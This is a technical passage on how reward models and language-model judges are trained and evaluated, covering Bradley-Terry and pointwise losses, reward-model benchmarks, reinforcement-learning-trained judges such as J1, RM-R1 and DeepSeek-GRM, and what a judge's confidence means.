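A judge can learn from the same preference pairs without producing a score for either response. The developer gives the judge the prompt and both responses, asks which is better, and trains it to answer with the token "A" or "B". The loss is minus the log-probability of the token for the response the rater preferred. For the 70–30 pair, the average loss is lowest when the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.7, so the token probability estimates the share of raters who prefer A.

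Like a Bradley-Terry model, the judge predicts the probability that one response is preferred to the other, but it reads both responses together. Its log-odds don't have to be the difference of two separate scores, so it can represent cyclic preferences. However, its answer may depend on the order of the responses. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, runs each judge twice with the responses swapped and averages the results. Developers can also train on both orders. Wang and colleagues gained 1.3 points on RewardBench by doing this.

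| Loss | Label | What the output estimates | Meaning of a single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise log loss | Preferred response | Log-odds that a rater prefers one response, from the score gap | None |
| Squared error | Rating | Expected rating | A point on the raters' scale |
| Cross-entropy | Correct or incorrect | Log-odds that the response is correct | Zero is an even chance |
| Ordinal loss | Preferred response, sometimes with quality levels | Probability of each rating | Anchored only by the quality levels |
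| Next-token loss for a pairwise judge | "A" or "B" | Probability that a rater prefers A | No single score |

### Whether the right order is enough

All of these losses aim at a number with a definite meaning, which may be more than the policy needs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. They call this property *order consistency*. If $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one, then for any two responses

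$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0$$

A reward model that outputs any strictly increasing function of the true reward ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. Best-of-*n* sampling would therefore choose the same response with either, even if the model distorts the differences between rewards.

The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the gaps between scores matter. Suppose the policy starts out equally likely to give three responses, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the KL penalty has $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy gives the best response 67% of the time. If the reward model scores the responses 0, 1 and 5, the order is unchanged, but the figure rises to 98%. In GRPO, the middle response has an advantage of zero under the true rewards but −0.46 under the distorted scores, so training on the distorted scores makes it less likely.

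An ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley-Terry model when only the order of the responses matters. Sun and colleagues split each preference pair into two training examples, labelling the chosen response 1 and the rejected one 0, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score. This score estimates the log-odds that a response beats a randomly drawn opponent. Suppose the opponents have Bradley-Terry strengths of 1 and 9, in equal numbers. A response of strength 3 wins 75% of its comparisons with the first kind and 25% with the second, or 50% overall, for a score of 0. A response of strength 9 wins 90% and 50%, or 70% overall, for a score of 0.85. The classifier ranks the two responses correctly but puts them 0.85 apart, when the true gap in log-strength is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

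More than 12,000 training runs compared the two approaches. They covered responses from six language models, two prompt datasets (helpfulness and harmlessness), three ways of sampling responses, six levels of label noise, four amounts of data, three kinds of reward model and five random seeds. The reward models were a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same network trained as a classifier, and a classifier made of decision trees. All three used fixed text embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter language model, which kept each run under 30 minutes on a single processor core.

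An existing reward model supplied the "true" rewards, and a simulated rater labelled each pair, picking the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta \Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in true reward and $\beta$ here sets the rater's accuracy. Between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong, depending on $\beta$. To test a reward model, the researchers had it pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt and looked up the true reward of its choice.

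The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated rater followed a Bradley-Terry model, up to a change of scale, so the model's assumptions held exactly in every run. Wrong assumptions about the raters therefore can't explain why it did worse than the classifiers at higher noise levels.

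This is good evidence that classifiers can rank responses well for best-of-*n*. The runs didn't train any policies with reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether the classifier's compressed gaps help or hurt there. The paper's theoretical guarantee is also of limited use, because it requires the reward model to agree with more than 85% of the noisy labels. In the default setting, about 30% of the labels were wrong, so even a perfect reward model would agree with only about 70% of them.

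In the same experiments, comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models, especially when the two responses to a single prompt were very similar. Such comparisons would also determine the prompt-dependent constant that comparisons within a single prompt leave undetermined. A simulated rater can make them easily, but it's less clear how a person should compare, for example, an answer about tax law with a poem.

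### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Before October 2024, no public dataset allowed a fair comparison between regression and Bradley-Terry models, because ratings and preferences came from separate datasets with different responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* supplied both for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response, then chose between the two on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", with no option for a tie. Three to five people labelled each pair. The team dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, leaving 7,118 pairs.

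The ratings and preferences were strongly correlated (0.90), but the preferences contained more detail. Raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

The team then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Training objective | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 |
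| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The scaled version multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

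A pair with a strong preference counts as if it appeared three times. The score therefore depends on how strongly raters prefer each response as well as how many prefer it. If 70 raters slightly prefer A and 30 strongly prefer B, the weighted totals are 70 for A and 90 for B, and the model will score B higher.

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differed by 0.3 points on RewardBench. The benchmark has 2,985 test pairs, so chance alone gives a score at this accuracy a standard error of about half a point. The two objectives performed about equally well once the Bradley-Terry loss used the strength of each preference.

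Combining them worked better. The team first trained a model on ratings, then trained it further with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. In the last step in the table, they increased the second stage's change to the model's weights by about half. The resulting model ranked first among more than 140 on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time.

### Reward-model benchmarks in 2026

Scores in the mid-90s left little room for improvement, and some models had an advantage from their training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of Skywork-Reward removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts for the second version. Some RewardBench labels also come from GPT-4 rather than people. The combined model from *HelpSteer2-Preference* nearly matched an earlier Skywork model on the difficult chat questions labelled by people, but trailed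 it by 11 to 19 points on those labelled by GPT-4. Skywork's training data included GPT-4 judgements, which may explain the gap.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026) is a harder replacement for RewardBench, built from new prompts written by people. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that it has 1,865 cases, and that in most of them the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

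RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect a small error when the worse response looks more polished. In a comparison reproduced in *Patterning in Practice*, an early 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 42.1% on the hardest setting, where guessing gets 50%, while a newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 93.5%. Scores on this benchmark are therefore approaching the maximum too. RM-Bench and the original RewardBench are both still in use, for example in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026). Many groups now report results on several benchmarks, and *RM-OPD* (2026) uses eight.

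These scores are an imperfect guide to a reward model's usefulness. Malik et al. found that *RewardBench 2* scores correlate strongly with results from best-of-*n* sampling, but that a good score isn't enough for good results from PPO. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites a finding from RMB, a benchmark covering 49 kinds of use, that accuracy on pairs correlates only weakly with how well the reward model aligns a policy. The test formats may explain part of the difference, since picking the best of four responses is closer to best-of-*n* sampling than choosing between two.

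### Differencing: less bias, sometimes more variance

A developer who has ratings can still use a pairwise loss, by fitting the difference between two ratings instead of the ratings themselves. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, worked out when this helps. They treat the problem as a contextual bandit in which the true reward has two parts:

$$r^*(x,y) = f(x,y) + b(x)$$

A rating has two parts, one that depends on the response and one that depends only on the prompt. The prompt part may be low for a hard question, for example, because raters give every answer low marks. It doesn't affect which response is best, but a pointwise loss has to fit it anyway. Subtracting the ratings of two responses to the same prompt removes the prompt part.

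Suppose a reward model predicts ratings as a linear function of the number of paragraphs alone. Answers of one and two paragraphs to an easy question get ratings of 8 and 9, and answers of five and six paragraphs to a hard question get 2 and 3. On both questions, an extra paragraph adds one point. But the best-fitting line through all four ratings has a slope of −1.35, because the long answers are to the hard question, so the model would pick the worse answer to each question. Fitting the differences between ratings on the same question gives the correct slope of +1. A model that could recognise hard questions would avoid the mistake without using differences.

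Differencing discards information. Suppose one response in twenty has some merit, such as a source that the user can check. The feature $h$ is 2 for these responses and 1 for the rest, the true reward is $w \cdot h$ with $w = 1$, and there is no prompt-only term. Each rating has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With two rated responses for each of 1,000 prompts, only about 95 pairs contain one response of each kind. In the other pairs, $h$ is the same for both responses, so the difference in their ratings contains no information about $w$. The pairwise estimate of $w$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/95} = 0.15$. The pointwise estimate uses all 2,000 ratings and has a standard error of 0.02.

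Most of that advantage comes from knowing that the reward is exactly proportional to $h$. If the model also has to estimate a constant shared by all prompts, the pointwise standard error rises to 0.10. This is still lower than the pairwise standard error, because a pointwise loss can compare a response with responses to other prompts.

Lee and colleagues prove that for scores that are weighted sums of features, neither the pointwise nor the pairwise loss is always better. The pairwise loss removes the bias from the prompt-only term by taking differences between responses to the same prompt, but its variance depends on how much those responses differ in the features that matter. In simulations, the pointwise loss led to better choices when there was no prompt-only term, and the pairwise loss overtook it as that term grew.

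They also tested both losses on language-model responses, using ratings from three existing reward models and linear scorers on a frozen model's hidden states. With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, the pairwise loss was clearly better for all three. With 512, it reduced the average shortfall from the best available response by 10% to 24%. Few preference datasets have close to 64 responses per prompt (InstructGPT's had four to nine), so the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary data. The theory covers squared error, and it is still unknown whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley-Terry loss.

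### Training a judge on critiques

Developers can train a judge to write a critique before its verdict, but supervised training requires example critiques. One way to get them is to ask a stronger language model to assess each response, then keep the critiques that end in the right verdict. Developers then train the judge to reproduce these critiques word by word. Zhang and colleagues brought this method to mathematics in 2024 with their *generative verifiers*, known as GenRM. The simplest version reads a problem and a solution and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The probability of "Yes" is the score. Another version writes a critique first, and was trained on critiques from another model that could see a reference solution.

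For a critique $c$ and verdict $v$, the loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(c \mid x) - \log p(v \mid x, c)$$

where $x$ now includes the responses. A critique of 200 tokens contributes 200 terms and the verdict only one, so most of the training signal concerns the wording of the critique. A judge can lower this loss a good deal by learning to sound like its teacher, without getting any better at telling which response is best.

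Training a judge to explain its verdicts doesn't always make it more accurate. *HelpSteer2-Preference* trained judges with and without explanations that human raters had written for their choices. The judge trained to give only a verdict scored 90.0 on RewardBench. The one trained to write an explanation first scored 88.1, or 86.1 when its training data had only one explanation per pair. The explanations helped slightly on difficult chat questions, but accuracy on mathematics and code fell from 90.9 to 84.9. All of these judges scored below the scalar models trained on the same responses. The dataset was small and the raters' explanations were free-form, so critiques from a stronger model might work better.

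A critique also changes what the probability of the verdict means. Once the judge has written a paragraph in favour of A, it gives the token "A" a probability close to 1. Suppose 70 of 100 training critiques for a pair favour A and the judge has learned this proportion. After any single critique, the probability of "A" will be near 1 or near 0, and the 70% appears only in the average over many critiques. With ten samples, the standard error of that average is about 0.14. A judge that gives its verdict without a critique estimates the 70% in one step.

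### Reading out the score

There are several ways to turn a given judge's output into a number. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on judges that decide whether a response meets a stated criterion.

The simplest way to get a score from a judge is to have it write "Yes" or "No" and count that as 1 or 0. This discards the judge's confidence, so a close decision counts the same as a certain one.

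Another way to get a score is to use the probabilities of the two tokens. If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.56 and "No" 0.24, with the rest spread over other words, the score is $0.56/(0.56+0.24) = 0.7$. For judges that give ratings, the equivalent score is the mean of the rating distribution. In the experiments on ordinal rewards, using the single most likely rating instead lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties.

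The third is a *probe*, a linear classifier trained on the frozen judge's hidden state. It is in effect a scalar reward model in which only the head is trained.

The table gives macro-F1 scores on science questions for judges of two sizes, before and after supervised fine-tuning on verdicts. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed and false detections, and gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels.

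| Judge | Written verdict | Token probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The small judge's hidden state evidently contained much more information about the criterion than its answers did. Part of the probe's lead over the untuned judges comes from its training on GPT-4o's labels, which they did not have. The fine-tuned judges were trained on such labels, but with a whole list of criteria at once, and were then tested on one criterion at a time. On a second dataset with a more uniform format, fine-tuning raised the weighted accuracy of the small judge's written verdicts from 0.52 to 0.90, slightly above the probe's 0.88.

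The probe also worked as a reward for training a policy. When GRPO used rewards from the probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score on the science criteria rose from 0.232 to 0.643. The score reached 0.594 with written verdicts from the untuned 8-billion-parameter judge, which took 10.7 times as long to judge.

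## Training a judge by reinforcement learning

Supervised training needs example reasoning traces, which preference pairs don't contain. With reinforcement learning, the judge generates its own traces, and training makes a trace more likely if its verdict matches the rater's.

### The judge as a policy

The judge takes the place that the policy has in RLHF. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, call this the dominant way to train judges and define it as follows:

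- The context is a prompt $x$ with two responses, $y_A$ and $y_B$.
- The action is everything the judge writes: a reasoning trace $t$, then a verdict $c$, which is A or B.
- The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the recorded preference $c^*$, and 0 otherwise.

Training maximises the expected reward

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}[c = c^*]\right]$$

where the average runs over the preference pairs in the dataset and over the judge's own outputs. $J$ is the judge's expected accuracy on the training labels. *RM-R1* uses the same objective with a KL penalty. No second reward model is needed, because a short program can find the verdict in the output and compare it with the label.

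A verdict counts as correct here if it matches the recorded preference. If the recorded preference for the 70–30 pair happens to be B, training will reward every trace that ends in a verdict for B.

### One update with eight samples

Suppose the judge writes eight outputs for one pair, and five end in the recorded verdict. The rewards are five 1s and three 0s. Their mean is 0.625 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375} = 0.48$, so GRPO gives these advantages:

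$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1 - 0.625}{0.48} = 0.77, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.625}{0.48} = -1.29$$

The update makes each of the five correct outputs more likely with weight 0.77 and each of the three wrong ones less likely with weight 1.29. The weights total 3.87 in each direction.

If the judge is right 95% of the time on a pair, all eight samples will be correct in about two-thirds of groups ($0.95^8 = 0.66$), and the rewards in those groups will have no effect. The judge therefore learns mostly from pairs on which its verdict varies.

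Some groups use rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. In standard GRPO this makes no difference. The mean becomes 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.97, so the advantages are still 0.77 and −1.29. *J1* reports a second version of its 8-billion-parameter judge, trained with an added negative reward for wrong verdicts. Since this change should have left the advantages as they were, the differences in accuracy between the two versions give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on one benchmark, fell by 2.6 and 6.3 points on two others, and moved by 0.3 points or less on the rest. Differences of two or three points between single training runs may therefore mean little, at least on the smaller benchmarks.

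### Why reasoning requires sampling

Reinforcement learning would be unnecessary if the judge wrote only a verdict. There are two possible verdicts, and the label fixes the reward of both. If the judge gives the recorded verdict a probability of $p$, its expected reward is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

The judge computes $p$ whenever it reads the pair, so developers can calculate the gradient of $p$ exactly. Estimating it from sampled verdicts would add noise without adding information. For example, let $p = 0.6$ and let $z$ be the log-odds of the recorded verdict. The exact gradient with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p) = 0.24$. A policy gradient would estimate this number by averaging samples, each of which contributes 0.4 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. With eight samples, the estimate has a standard error of 0.07.

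A trace changes this. The probability of the recorded verdict is now a sum over every trace the judge might write:

$$P(c^* \mid x) = \sum_t \pi(t \mid x)\, \pi(c^* \mid x, t)$$

where $x$ includes the two responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{2500}$ possible traces of 500 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum. The dataset doesn't say which traces are good, either. Developers can supply traces and train on them with a supervised loss, or they can sample traces from the judge and reward those that lead to the right verdict.

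The gradient of the sum has two parts:

$$\nabla P(c^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\pi(c^* \mid x, t)\, \nabla \log \pi(t \mid x) + \nabla \pi(c^* \mid x, t)\right]$$

The first part adjusts the reasoning, and the second adjusts the verdict that follows. Both require sampling traces but not verdicts. Developers could reward each trace with the probability that the judge assigns to the recorded verdict after writing the trace. Since the judge is usually almost certain of its verdict by then, using the ordinary 0/1 reward instead loses little.

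The difficulty is therefore in finding useful reasoning. The label determines the reward of any output once the judge has written it, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem the learner doesn't know what reward the actions it didn't take would have earned.

Every token in an output shares one advantage, so the update also reinforces or discourages good and bad reasoning together. If a judge picks sensible criteria but applies them carelessly and reaches the wrong verdict, the update makes both the criteria and the careless work less likely. Conversely, a flawed critique earns the full reward if its verdict happens to be right, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*.

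Hong and colleagues instead trained the judge using short explanations that annotators had written for their preferences. They gave the explanation to a second copy of the judge and trained the judge to match that copy's next-token probabilities at each token of the judge's own output. In 102 sampled outputs, the words that named and defined criteria made up 17% of the tokens but 44% of the total divergence between the two copies, so the training signal was concentrated where the judge chose what to look for. The best version, which ignored the tokens where the explanation most reduced the copy's uncertainty, beat reinforcement learning by 2 to 9 percentage points on subjective categories and was about level on objective ones. The method requires written explanations, which many preference datasets lack.

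### J1: both response orders

Meta trained its judge J1 to give the same verdict on two responses regardless of their order. The 22,000 training pairs are synthetic. For 17,000 requests from real chatbot users, the worse response answers a deliberately altered version of the request. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response has the wrong final answer. Each training batch contains every pair in both orders, and in one version the judge earns a reward only if it picks the better response both times.

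The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter judge on pairs of right and wrong answers from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a large benchmark. The pointwise judge in the last row scores each response separately, so it can't be inconsistent, but it can give both responses the same score.

| Judge | Correct in one order (%) | Correct in both orders (%) | Verdict changes, or tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
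| Before training | 54.7 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| One random order per pair | 58.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Both orders | 59.2 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Both orders, reward for consistency | 58.4 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Pointwise | – | 53.8 | 9.4 |

Adding the second order to the data made almost no difference to consistency. Making the reward depend on both orders helped more but slightly reduced accuracy. The middle column overstates the pointwise judge's large lead, because a pairwise judge gets no credit for a pair when its verdict changes with the order. With ties broken at random, the pointwise judge would be right about 58.5% of the time, the same as the pairwise judges in a single order.

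### RM-R1: distillation first

RM-R1 starts with supervised training on about 8,700 reasoning traces from stronger models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and continues with reinforcement learning. Following its prompt, the judge first classifies each request. For a mathematics, coding or knowledge question, the judge solves the problem itself and checks the two responses against its own solution. For an ordinary conversation, it writes a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and uses it to compare the responses.

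For example, on a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, a judge trained by reinforcement learning alone preferred a tidy list that included symptoms not typical of the disease. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and chose the other response.

On RewardBench, the original 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8%. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5%. Adding the rubrics raised it to 90.1%, then the classification step to 90.8%, and distillation before reinforcement learning to 91.4%. Reinforcement learning alone therefore produced two thirds of the improvement, although *RM-R1* concludes that it is insufficient. Each later gain is close to the standard error of a RewardBench score, which is half a point.

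Distillation made training steadier, and the reward rose smoothly. Without it, the judge's traces grew longer throughout training and the reward dropped sharply near the end. Allowing longer traces also helped, as average accuracy improved when the limit on the judge's output was raised from 512 to 8,192 tokens.

### Reward Reasoning Models: no example traces

*Reward Reasoning Model* trains judges without example traces. The judges start from DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, which already reason at length about other problems. They learn to judge through GRPO on about 420,000 preference pairs, with 16 outputs sampled per pair. Each output gets a reward of 1 if it picks the preferred response and −1 if it doesn't.

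The trained judge compares exactly two responses at a time, so using it to train a policy requires converting its verdicts into a reward for each response. One way is to compare each of eight responses to a prompt with four others chosen at random, then use the resulting Elo ratings as rewards. That takes 32 verdicts per prompt, each with its own reasoning trace. A knockout tournament takes only seven, since each verdict eliminates one response. It suits best-of-*n* sampling, where only the winner matters. When picking the best of eight solutions to mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter judge reached 90.0% accuracy with a knockout and 90.3% with Elo ratings.

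### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, critiques and voting

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that can score any number of responses. It writes principles for the request, uses them to critique the responses, and then scores each response from 1 to 10. The reward is 1 if the best response scores strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. When there is only one response, the reward is 1 if its score equals the recorded rating, and −1 otherwise.

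Before reinforcement learning, developers fine-tune the judge on its own successful attempts. They sample several outputs per example, discard those with the wrong ranking, and drop examples as too easy if every attempt succeeds. If an example is too hard for the model to get right in a few attempts, they can put the answer in the prompt, though the resulting critiques sometimes take shortcuts.

After training, DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same responses several times and add up the scores. If one response scores 7, 8 and 6 and another scores 7, 6 and 7, the first wins by 21 to 20. With 32 samples, the totals range from 32 to 320, so they separate close responses better than a single score out of ten. A separate scalar model, trained with cross-entropy, predicts whether each critique ranked the responses correctly, and the totals include only scores from the half most likely to be right.

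Average accuracy across four test sets was 69.9% for a single judgement, 71.0% with 32 votes, and 72.8% with the filter. Leaving out the principles lowered single-judgement accuracy to 67.5%. Reinforcement learning also increased the gain from eight votes, from 1.5 points to 2.7.

### Scoring one response at a time

A pointwise judge, like a scalar reward model, runs once per response rather than once per pair, but preference pairs contain no scores to train it on.

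The pointwise version of J1 avoids this problem by judging the two responses separately. If the preferred response gets the higher score, both outputs receive a reward of 1. However, each output's reward depends on one random score for the other response, so a sensible critique can go unrewarded because the other critique gave its response far too high a score.

Two later methods compare each score with an average. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, and Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, have the judge score each response several times. An output about the preferred response earns a reward if its score is above the rejected response's average, and an output about the rejected response earns one if its score is below the preferred response's average. Here is an example with four samples each and the ±1 rewards that IRPM uses:

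| Response | Sampled scores | Average | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 6.5 | 1, 1, 1, −1 |
| Rejected | 7, 6, 4, 3 | 5.0 | −1, 1, 1, 1 |

In IRPM, GRPO then computes advantages separately for each response. The critique that gave the preferred response a 5 has an advantage of −1.73, and the other three have 0.58 each. The judge becomes less likely to write whatever led it to the low score of 5.

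Song and colleagues derived their method from the Bradley-Terry model, but the most direct version failed. It rewards a score $s$ for the preferred response with the average of $\sigma(s - s')$ over the rejected response's scores $s'$, so a larger gap always earns more. Suppose the rejected response always gets a 2 and the preferred one gets 8, 8, 8 and 9. All four scores rank the responses correctly and earn almost identical rewards, 0.9975 for each 8 and 0.9991 for the 9. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is tiny, so the 9 gets an advantage of 1.73 and each 8 gets −0.58. The judge therefore learns to give ever more extreme scores, and in the experiment training collapsed. Comparing each score with the other response's average score avoids this, because all four scores earn a reward of 1 and their advantages are zero.

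### What a pointwise judge's score means

The comparison-to-average reward depends only on the order of the scores. A one-point lead gets the same reward as a five-point lead, so the gap between two scores, unlike in a Bradley-Terry model, isn't the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. Training teaches the judge which response should score higher, but what a score of 8 means depends on the base model and the wording of the judge's instructions.

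IRPM partly fixes the scale by using the strength of each preference. A score has to beat the other side's average by more than one point if the pair is labelled "much better", but any lead is enough if it is labelled "better". Song and colleagues left out the pairs with the weakest preferences because including them lowered accuracy by about two points.

They describe the scores as comparable across sets of candidates, which is true for a single prompt because the judge reads each response alone, so adding a response wouldn't affect the other scores. But the reward never compares responses to different prompts, so nothing in training makes the scores comparable across prompts. The same is true of Bradley-Terry scores.

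Whole-number scores also produce ties. IRPM's 32-billion-parameter judge gave both responses the same score on 8.2% of test pairs. Averaging two samples per response cut this to 2.3%, and averaging eight cut it to 0.5%. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 77.2% with one sample to 81.4% with eight.

When Song and colleagues used the judges to train a policy, each training step took 210 seconds with the pointwise judge and 560 with a pairwise one. The pointwise judge took 22 hours longer to train, but it saved 61 hours of policy training. A Bradley-Terry model was faster than either because it writes no text.

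### Comparisons on the same training data

Most of these projects also trained a model without reinforcement learning on the same or nearly the same data. Scores are percentages.

| Judge | Compared with | Test | Comparison model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 70B | Direct preference optimization | PPE | 67.9 | 69.6 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Supervised, verdict only | Average of three benchmarks | 77.4 | 81.2 |
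| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | Verdict only | RewardBench | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | Bradley-Terry | Average of four test sets | 68.6 | 69.9 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | Bradley-Terry | RewardBench | 86.3 | 84.3 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | Bradley-Terry | RM-Bench | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| IRPM, 32B | Bradley-Terry | Average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 71.6 | 77.1 |

The judges trained by reinforcement learning do better in six of the seven comparisons, but in every row except the first they also write reasoning and the other model doesn't. The table therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from the training objective. In the first row, J1's comparison model also reasons, but it was trained by direct preference optimization, which teaches the judge to prefer some of its traces to others, and not by a supervised loss on labels or traces.

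In RM-R1, a judge trained with a supervised loss on about 9,000 reasoning traces averaged 79.2%, compared with 77.4% for one trained only on verdicts from the full dataset. Adding reinforcement learning on the rest of the data raised the average to 81.2%. So the supervised reasoning traces account for about half of the 3.8-point gap, and reinforcement learning and the extra data together account for the rest. The pattern is similar in DeepSeek-GRM, where fine-tuning the model on its own successful critiques gave 68.8% and reinforcement learning added 1.1 points.

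Reasoning can also help without any training on preferences. Before training, the model behind IRPM averaged 72.9% when asked to judge, more than the Bradley-Terry model that Song and colleagues trained from it on 21,000 pairs. The model behind PaTaRM scored 71.0% on RM-Bench before training, slightly above its Bradley-Terry version. Reinforcement learning then improved IRPM by about 4 points and PaTaRM by about 8, although PaTaRM's gain includes an initial round of supervised fine-tuning. When Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to output a score without a critique, it did 2.4 points worse than the full version.

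The averages hide differences between kinds of question. The 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model scored 98.3% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, compared with 90.9% for its verdict-only counterpart, but 81.1% compared with 85.1% on the difficult chat questions. The Bradley-Terry model in the DeepSeek-GRM comparison beat DeepSeek-GRM on both parts of PPE, scoring 66.7% to 59.8% on telling right answers from wrong ones, but did much worse on the other two test sets. Reasoning traces seem to help most when the judge can check an answer by working through it, but the PPE result doesn't fit that explanation.

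### Judges at frontier laboratories

In 2024, DeepSeek was already using DeepSeek-V3 to grade its own answers to open-ended questions by voting over its judgments (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*). Taking six votes raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%.

DeepSeek-V4 relies on judging more heavily than its predecessor. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that it replaced scalar reward models with a judge guided by rubrics, and that the policy itself acts as the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds that DeepSeek uses this judge for tasks whose answers are hard to verify. The judge's verdicts probably affect the final model indirectly, because *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models for different domains with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then training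 a single model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them.

Agnihotri and Kapoor describe the reward for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 as the model's own critique of its responses, based on rubrics and pairwise comparisons. For Kimi K3, a judge that works as an agent writes a rubric for the task, then ranks the candidate responses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. The tournament resembles those in *Reward Reasoning Model*, and the judge writes its rubric first, as in RM-R1.

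The survey notes that companies often document such practices only partly, so it is hard to tell how closely their training follows the published methods. Agnihotri and Kapoor also found that none of the reports on DeepSeek-GRM, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 says whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

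## Log-likelihood and expected accuracy: what the model's confidence means

Supervised training and reinforcement learning can teach a judge different levels of confidence from the same labels. A judge's confidence in answer A is the probability $p$ that its output ends in a verdict for A, averaged over all the reasoning traces it might write. Developers can estimate $p$ by running the judge many times and calculating the fraction of verdicts for A.

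### Two optima for one pair

On the pair where 70 of 100 raters prefer A, the average log loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$. A reward of 1 for matching the recorded label and 0 otherwise has the expected value

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

This is a straight line, and it is highest at $p = 1$.

| Confidence in A | Average log loss | Expected 0/1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
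| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.70 |

The log loss therefore trains the judge to predict the share of raters who prefer A, while the 0/1 reward trains it to always give the majority's answer. If developers take the more probable verdict, both judges pick A and match 70% of the labels. If they sample a verdict instead, the judge trained with log loss, whose confidence in A is 0.7, matches only 58%.

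In the *Reward Modeling* chapter of his textbook, Lambert notes that maximising the expected probability of the labels differs from maximising their expected log-probability. The difference comes from the objective, not from sampling. A judge that writes only a verdict needs no sampling, but it would still move to $p = 1$ if developers trained it to maximise the exact value of $0.3 + 0.4p$.

### Confident mistakes and wrong labels

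For a single label, let $p$ be the probability that the judge gives to the recorded verdict. The identity behind the policy gradient also links the two objectives:

$$\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$$

An update that raises expected accuracy is the supervised update multiplied by $p$, the probability the judge assigns to the recorded verdict. If $p$ is 1%, the update is a hundred times smaller than the supervised one.

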